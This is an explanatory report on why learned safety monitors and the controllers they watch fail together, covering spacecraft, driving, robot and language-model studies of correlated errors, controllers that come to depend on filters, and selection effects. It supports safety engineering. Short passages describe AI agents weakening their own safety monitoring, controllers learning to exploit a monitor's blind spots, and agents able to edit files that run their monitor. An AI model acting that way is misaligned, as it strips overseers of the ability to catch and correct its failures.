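Shared failures include failures of sensors that both channels use, and these can soon account for most of the remaining risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that InnoCube's network causes a dangerous spin once in 1,000 days, that the code for its spin limit has a 1 percent chance of containing a flaw, and that the gyroscope sticks during a turn once in 100,000 days. The bound is then one uncaught spin in 50,000 days. A proof that made a flaw in the code a thousand times less likely would only halve that rate. To reduce it much further, the satellite would need a second, independent sensor.

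To support a claim of perfection, engineers need a precise statement of what the monitor must do, good reason to believe that this statement covers the danger, and preferably a machine-checked proof that the code satisfies it. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* discusses how the record of earlier, similar systems can also help. Littlewood and Rushby consider it credible that a suitable channel has a chance of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. But a single failure in the final tests invalidates the claim, and engineers must replace the whole channel.

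Littlewood and Rushby also recommend taking the monitor's rule from the safety argument for the whole vehicle, because the requirements for a single component are often wrong. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer in charge calculated the right commands for the pumps but could not send them. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer was designed to ignore it unless both fuel computers had failed. They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks instead, which could have raised an alarm much earlier in the flight.

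### How false alarms enter

The A340's designers may have suppressed the warning to avoid false alarms. An uncaught failure requires both a controller failure and an imperfect monitor, apart from shared causes, so its probability is the product of two small numbers. A monitor can raise a false alarm on its own, however good the controller is. Littlewood and Rushby therefore include both in the total:

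risk = (cost of an uncaught failure) × (rate of uncaught failures) + (cost of a false alarm) × (rate of false alarms)

By one estimate, a monitor is very useful even if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is capable of missing a failure. If false alarms are harmful, however, the chance that it is capable of raising one may have to be as low as 1 in a million. Engineers can accept a higher chance if tests show that even a flawed monitor would seldom raise a false alarm, or if they make the response to an alarm less harmful.

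A monitor that works exactly as designed can still do damage if its rule is wrong. In May 1997 the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. The aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second, a rate that the designers of a monitor had considered physically implausible. The monitor therefore treated the correct roll data as a sign of a faulty connection and triggered a reset.

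The monitor had followed its rule exactly, as had the filter that rejected Hakuto-R's radar readings. Littlewood and Rushby apply the idea of perfection only to whether a monitor follows its rule. How well the rule matches the danger varies by situation, so engineers have to treat that match as a question of reliability.

### Fixed rules and fitted networks

InnoCube's spin limit is a good candidate for a claim of perfection. The code compares three measured numbers with a constant, so engineers could prove it correct and test it thoroughly. The rule also matches the danger closely, so the main remaining weakness is the hardware that the monitor shares with the network.

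Engineers can hardly make the same claim about a fitted network. They use learned monitors mostly for dangers they cannot define, and without a definition they cannot prove that a monitor catches every case. Tests also tend to show quickly that a learned monitor is imperfect, as they did for the text model on Sinha and colleagues' drone.

A network can be an exception if engineers have a written condition to check it against, as Henzinger and colleagues had for their neural certificates, but most learned monitors have no such condition.

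Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, consider a "quasi-perfect" channel, whose probability of failure is extremely small but not zero. Showing that a probability is so small takes a lot of testing. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that to be 99 percent confident that a channel fails on no more than 1 demand in 10,000, engineers need about 46,000 realistic demands without a failure. For a monitor, each demand is a controller failure that it should catch, so it would have to catch about 46,000 realistic controller failures without missing any.

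## Why might a learned monitor fail together with the controller it watches?

Such a test would check the monitor with only one particular controller. Engineers often retrain neural networks, as InnoCube's team did after launch, and each retraining can change which mistakes the network makes. A monitor that caught the old mistakes may be poor at catching the new ones.

### A safer driver in a less safe car

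*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) measured this effect in a driving simulator. A neural network drove the car, and a monitor without machine learning braked for obstacles. The monitor had its own laser scanner (LiDAR) and used two successive scans to estimate the distance and relative speed of objects ahead.

Terrosi and colleagues saved the network at five stages of training and ran each version through 2,400 scenarios, each ending when the car crashed or arrived. They then replayed each run and let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the crash, so it could prevent crashes but not cause them. The table compares two of the versions in the lightest traffic.

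| | Version 2 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Share of crashes the monitor prevented | 76% | 57% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.120 | 0.125 |

Without the monitor, version 5 had 0.21 fewer crashes per kilometre than version 2. But the monitor also prevented 0.21 fewer, so in net terms the extra training removed only crashes that the monitor could already handle. In traffic with twice as many vehicles, version 5 crashed 26 percent less often than version 2 when neither had the monitor, but 18 percent more often when both did. An engineer who measured the monitor's success with version 2 and assumed the same for version 5 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over all traffic levels, but the simulation gave 0.174.

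The monitor had a separate sensor and used a different method, so a wiring diagram would not have shown the problem. It is unclear how common the problem is. The five versions came from a single, immature network that crashed about once every 3.4 kilometres at its best. With the monitor, the car was much safer running version 5 than version 1. Terrosi and colleagues conclude only that people making a safety argument cannot assume the effect is rare.

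A learned monitor can lose its usefulness in the same way. It can also share data, sensors, internal state or a base model with the controller.

### The same simulator

Engineers usually train a controller in a simulator and often fit its monitor to simulated runs too. Anything the simulator leaves out is then missing from the training data of both. For example, InnoCube's network worked despite a start-up delay in the wheels that its simulator left out. If the delay had made the network fail, a learned monitor fitted to the same simulator would have had no example of that failure.

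BetterNet has some protection against this. Hobbs and colleagues trained their controller on a textbook model of the physics and fitted BetterNet to a more detailed simulation, so BetterNet might detect trouble that the controller's training left out. Neither simulation included effects unknown to the engineers. BetterNet's outlier score should flag those, but it can rise only if they change the activations BetterNet reads.

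A monitor can miss failures that its training data doesn't cover, as a test on a physical robot shows. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes a monitor trained on a small number of failed attempts. On a task with two cups, it caught 8 of 14 failures (57 percent) with one false alarm. That average hid a large difference between kinds of failure. The monitor caught all six failures on the second cup but missed all four on the first, because those attempts ended before the robot reached any state the monitor had learned.

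The small number of attempts does not fully explain the monitor's weaker results on the two physical tasks. With equally few simulated attempts, its median probability of ranking a failing run above a successful one was 0.86 to 1.00, compared with 0.5 for guessing. On the physical tasks, the probabilities were 0.70 and 0.60.

This experiment did not test whether the same gap also caused the robot's failures. There seems to be no published measurement of how often a controller and a monitor trained in the same simulator fail together because of something the simulator left out. Engineers could measure this with fairly little effort by removing a known effect, such as wheel friction, from the simulator and training both the controller and the monitor without it. They could then restore the effect, count the joint failures, and repeat the test with a monitor whose training included the effect.

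### The same sensors

A stuck gyroscope could mislead both InnoCube's network and its rotation limit. A learned monitor fitted to all the telemetry may do better than a fixed limit, because it might flag an abnormal combination of readings that may each be normal, such as the wheels speeding up while the gyroscope reads zero. This works only if some of the monitor's readings do not come from the faulty sensor. *RoboMonitor* needs no access to the robot's controller, but if they share a camera, glare could still mislead both.

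Al-Eryani calculated that, in a mobile phone network under attack, three measurements the attacker could not influence raised the number of false channels the monitor could tolerate from two to six. A monitor that read only the controller's own messages could tolerate none, however well it detected ordinary faults. These figures come from a proof and a model of one network. Nobody seems to have measured how often a learned controller and a learned monitor fail together when they share a sensor.

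### A monitor inside the controller

A monitor that reads a controller's activations can only use information the controller has kept. If a clear runway and a runway with a small obstacle produce the same activations, the monitor must give both the same score, however it is trained. The risk of both failing together is greatest in the cases that matter most, where the controller fails because it has discarded the relevant detail.

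Activations also contain much information that is irrelevant to failure. *ActProbe* (2026) reports that a robot controller's internal features mix the scene's appearance with the robot's behaviour, which makes it harder for a small monitor to work on new tasks, and proposes a detector that reads only the robot's actions. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) tests whether a simple monitor of the robot controller OpenVLA's internal state still works after the scene's appearance changes. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) reports that this type of monitor can identify in hindsight the moments before a failure, but also raises many warnings on normal runs.

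The most direct evidence on shared errors comes from language models. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested pairs of models on the same claims and compared their written answers with probes, which are simple classifiers that judge a claim from a model's activations. In their written answers, both models in a pair accepted 13.3 percent of the false claims, compared with 9.1 percent for the probes.

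The probes did better because they were more accurate. Their errors were no more independent than those of the written answers, with a correlation of 0.28 compared with 0.25. Reading activations can therefore make a monitor more accurate without making its errors more independent. However, each probe in this study read a different model. A probe that reads the model it checks might share more errors with it, but the study did not test this.

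### The same pretrained model

Engineers build many newer robot controllers by taking a large model already trained on general text and images and adapting it to the robot with much less data. A monitor may start from the same model and share the controller's mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two language models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. In one set of multiple-choice results, from 71 models, the average was 60 percent, while random choice among the wrong answers would give 33 percent. In another set, from 349 models, the average was 42 percent, while random choice would give 13 percent.

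Suppose a monitor answers each question itself and raises an alarm if its answer differs from the controller's. It misses a mistake only if it gives the same wrong answer. If the monitor is wrong on half of the questions that the controller gets wrong, and the two give the same answer 60 percent of the time when both are wrong, the monitor misses 30 percent of the controller's mistakes. If they chose their wrong answers at random, they would match about a third of the time, and the monitor would miss 17 percent.

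In the larger set, sharing a base architecture raised agreement by 7.6 percentage points, and sharing a developer raised it by 6.6. Two of Meta's Llama models, one apparently built on the other, chose the same wrong answer 97 percent of the time. Such a connection is not always visible from the models' labels. A Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer 99.9 percent of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

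In the smaller set, the regression also implies that two models agree on wrong answers about 13 percentage points more often when each is one standard deviation more accurate than average. Sharing a developer added only about two points.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

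The measure is zero for models that agree only as much as their accuracies predict, and it accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer. Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and similarity still rose with capability.

The researchers also had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether answers from 39 models were right or wrong. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model as 71 percent correct and a larger Llama model as 67 percent correct, although the small model had scored 41 percent and the larger one 51 percent on the multiple-choice version of the test.

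### From exam questions to control

These results are weak evidence about a controller like InnoCube's, a small network that engineers trained from scratch to turn a satellite. Multiple-choice questions could also exaggerate the problem, because they have few wrong answers and those are often tempting. A controller chooses repeatedly from a continuous range of commands, and feedback often lets it correct a small error before it causes harm. An incorrect answer key can also make two correct models appear to share a mistake.

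Models also share errors on tasks other than multiple choice. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models estimated unknown quantities and tended to err on the same items in the same direction. The correlation was about 0.65 on measures that limit the influence of extreme values. An audit found possible mistakes in 5.5 percent of the reference answers, too few to explain most of the error.

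Difficulty alone doesn't obviously explain the trend either. Goel and colleagues found only slightly higher similarity on harder questions. They did not establish its cause, but the trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions.

The evidence applies most directly to robots whose controller and monitor both use pretrained models. A language model that helps fly a drone and another that judges whether its landing site is safe could easily make the same mistake about an unusual object. Even for such robots, nobody appears to have compared how often the controller and monitor fail together when they share a base model and when they use different ones.

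### A controller that adapts to its monitor

Engineers often put runtime assurance around a controller during training to keep its exploration within safe states, as Hobbs and colleagues recommend. The risk is that the controller comes to rely on this protection.

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 controllers to look for this effect. In one task, a simulated spacecraft had to come within 20 metres of another at less than 0.2 metres per second. A Simplex-style filter could hand control to a backup controller. Hamilton and colleagues tested the trained controllers with the filter on and off. The table gives results for one training algorithm.

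| Task and training | Success with filter on | Success with filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Docking in two dimensions, interventions free | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions, interventions penalised | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions, interventions free | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions, interventions penalised | 89% | 92% |

Without a penalty, the algorithm pairs the controller's command with the result of the backup's command. If the controller orders full speed close to the other craft and the backup brakes instead, the training data record full speed as the command that led to a safe approach, so training does not discourage the controller from ordering it again.

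Whether a controller came to depend on the filter varied with the random seed for each training run, and controllers that learned to balance a pendulum succeeded every time with or without the filter. Penalising the filter's interventions made dependence less likely but did not always prevent it. The most reliable results came from training without a filter and penalising the controller for breaking limits, much as InnoCube's designers penalised fast rotation. This method is easy to use in a simulator but unsuitable for training on real hardware.

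A controller may also perform better if it adapts to its filter. *FAITH* (2026) found that controllers earned less reward, and were sometimes slightly less safe, if their training did not account for the filter's effect. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), disabling the protection roughly doubled a measure of position error for a cart balancing a pole and tripled it for a quadrotor. But a filter that the controller relies on in normal operation is no longer a second line of defence, because if the filter fails, the craft is left with a controller that depends on it.

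If a controller is trained against a learned monitor and each alarm lowers its score, it can improve either by avoiding danger or by moving into dangerous states that the monitor wrongly rates as safe. The score does not distinguish between the two. Using several monitors helps only if their errors differ, because an error that all of them share produces no disagreement, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes.

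Using the monitor to select a controller can make the two fail together, even if the monitor's alarms are never used in training. Suppose engineers train 100 networks, 20 have a dangerous flaw, and the monitor reliably flags 18 of those. The engineers discard the 18 and choose one of the remaining 82. This cuts the chance of a flaw from 20 percent to 2.4 percent, but any flaw that remains is one the monitor misses. A monitor that caught 90 percent of the flaws in development would then catch none in flight, so engineers need a different monitor for flight.

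Hamilton and colleagues measured controllers' dependence on a fixed filter, but there seem to be no published measurements of vehicle controllers learning to evade a learned monitor.

### What is new compared with spacecraft

Spacecraft engineers can treat most hardware faults, such as worn bearings and bits flipped by radiation, as unaffected by monitoring. Training, however, can change a learned controller in any way that improves its score, including ways that reduce the alarms without reducing the danger. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that AI agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks.

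Retraining is a less novel problem, since spacecraft have also failed after engineers changed something and kept an old check, as when ispace moved Hakuto-R's landing site. But such changes are occasional, and engineers can usually list them. A retrained network may have thousands of new weights and no description of how its behaviour changed. Terrosi and colleagues point out that safety engineering has traditionally kept changes small and documented them, while machine-learning developers expect to change their systems often.

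### Separate sensors, data and model families

Of these remedies, separate sensors have the best support, from both Al-Eryani's proof and the record of spacecraft failures. They protect against bad measurements, but a monitor that has them can still be bad at detecting the controller's remaining mistakes, as the monitor with its own LiDAR was.

Using different model families reduces shared errors less than many engineers assume. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of probes from the same family with pairs from different families. With one type of probe, mixing families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

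A learned monitor can fail together with its controller because their errors can be correlated. If two models each accept a share *p* of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both accept is *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

| Each model's error rate | Correlation | Both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 15% | 0.36 | 6.8% |

In this example, cutting each model's error rate by a quarter prevents more joint failures than mixing model families to reduce correlation. An engineer who chooses a less accurate monitor for variety may therefore end up with more joint failures. Other results also suggest that it is hard to make errors independent by choosing different models. In the study of numerical estimates, models from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than models from different families. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric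 Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of model built for grading.

There is almost no direct evidence from control on whether different training data would make a monitor less likely to fail together with its controller. The case of the robot that failed on the first cup suggests that adding data on a missing kind of failure would help, but engineers can add that data only after they know what is missing.

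Adding more models has limits too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent. A monitor could use this by raising an alarm whenever any model disagreed, since it needs only a reason to stop, not the right answer.

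*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine models were all wrong on 51 items, when independent errors would have made them all wrong on fewer than one. It estimates that the nine models carried about as much information as two independent ones. They were all right on 290 items, and on the remaining 66 percent some were right and some wrong, so a rule that stopped at any disagreement would have raised an alarm on at least 66 percent of the items.

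### A fixed check and a separate switch

Engineers can also put a simple, non-learned check beneath the learned monitor. A fixed limit shares no training data with the network, and it does not change when engineers retrain the network or the learned monitor. In Terrosi and colleagues' simulation, the fixed monitor reduced crashes with every version of the network, and with version 5 in light traffic it still prevented more than half of the crashes. Hobbs and colleagues combine the two kinds of protection on their satellite, but without an analysis of the guardrails, we can't tell from the flight how much the combination adds.

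Fixed checks remove some shared causes of failure but do not guarantee that the vehicle is safe. A check can use the same sensor as the controller, and retraining can shift the controller's failures to situations the check does not cover.

Another safeguard is to give the monitor authority that the controller cannot change. Solar Orbiter's designers did this by keeping mode changes out of the control algorithms. InnoCube's network outputs only three torque commands, so it cannot edit the Safety Cage's limits, even though both run on the same processor. The risk is greater for a software agent that can edit code or settings, because its ordinary work may include the files that run its monitor. The case for separate authority rests on this reasoning and on spacecraft practice, as there seem to be no experiments comparing learned systems with and without it. Separate authority also protects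 only against interference, since a monitor that nobody can switch off may still miss the failure.

### Measuring the pair

Terrosi and colleagues recommend testing the controller and monitor together after every change to the controller. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) provides measures for this. Safety gain is how much safer the system is with the monitor than without it. Residual hazard is how much more dangerous the monitored system is than one whose model makes no mistakes. A third measure covers what is lost to unnecessary interruptions. In the driving simulation, measuring the residual hazard, rather than scoring the network and the monitor separately, would have shown immediately that the car was no safer with version 5.

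The difficulty is collecting enough failures. About 100 crashes with each version would probably be enough to detect a drop in the monitor's success rate from 76 to 57 percent. If a controller fails once in 1,000 flights, collecting 100 crashes would take roughly 100,000 flights per version. Engineers would have to run nearly all of them in a simulator, and would miss failures caused by whatever the simulator leaves out.

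Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check that does not require knowing the right answers. They give two models a pair of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72." A model that accepts both claims is wrong about one, so if the two models each accept both, they share an error. In the paper's example, both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs. In six of those 10, both also accept the true claim, so the check shows a shared error rate of at least 6 percent, while the real rate is 10 percent.

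The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. This is a serious limit, because a model trained to be consistent mostly makes this kind of error. A high result is good evidence that two models are not independent, but a low result does not show that they are.

Engineers can also update the monitor as the controller changes. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* notes that they usually fit robot monitors before deployment and then leave them fixed. Its method adjusts the monitor's last layer after each run, using only whether the run succeeded. This suits a robot that can drop a cup and try again. But a satellite may not survive the failure its monitor would learn from, and after each update, earlier test results no longer describe the monitor in use.

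### What a partly dependent monitor still catches

A learned monitor can still be useful when its errors are correlated with the controller's. In the arithmetic example with a 20 percent error rate and a correlation of 0.26, the second model rejects 59 percent of the false claims that the first accepts, compared with 80 percent if their errors were independent. This difference matters a great deal to an engineer who has multiplied two small probabilities to get a safety figure, but much less to one deciding whether to have a monitor at all, provided that false alarms do little harm.

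The robot that caught 8 of 14 failures was doing a task that would be hard to write a rule for. Liu and colleagues tested seven learned monitors on three real robot tasks and scored them by balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 0.5. Their own monitor, ReAP, scored 0.71 on folding cloth, 0.90 on stacking plates and 0.80 on picking up cubes. These scores may partly reflect how long failed runs last, as in the comparison between FIPER and a clock. Still, a satellite operator with no other way to detect such failures might reasonably accept a monitor this accurate as an adviser.

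The monitors also had different weaknesses. FIPER matched ReAP on the cubes but scored only 0.51 on the cloth. A monitor called LogpZO did almost as well as ReAP on the plates but scored 0.63 on the cubes. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* reports that a set of specialised monitors, some for erratic movements and others for lack of progress, allowed earlier and more reliable intervention than any one of them alone. Engineers can use a learned monitor to slow the vehicle down or call an operator without relying on it in the calculation that shows the vehicle is safe.
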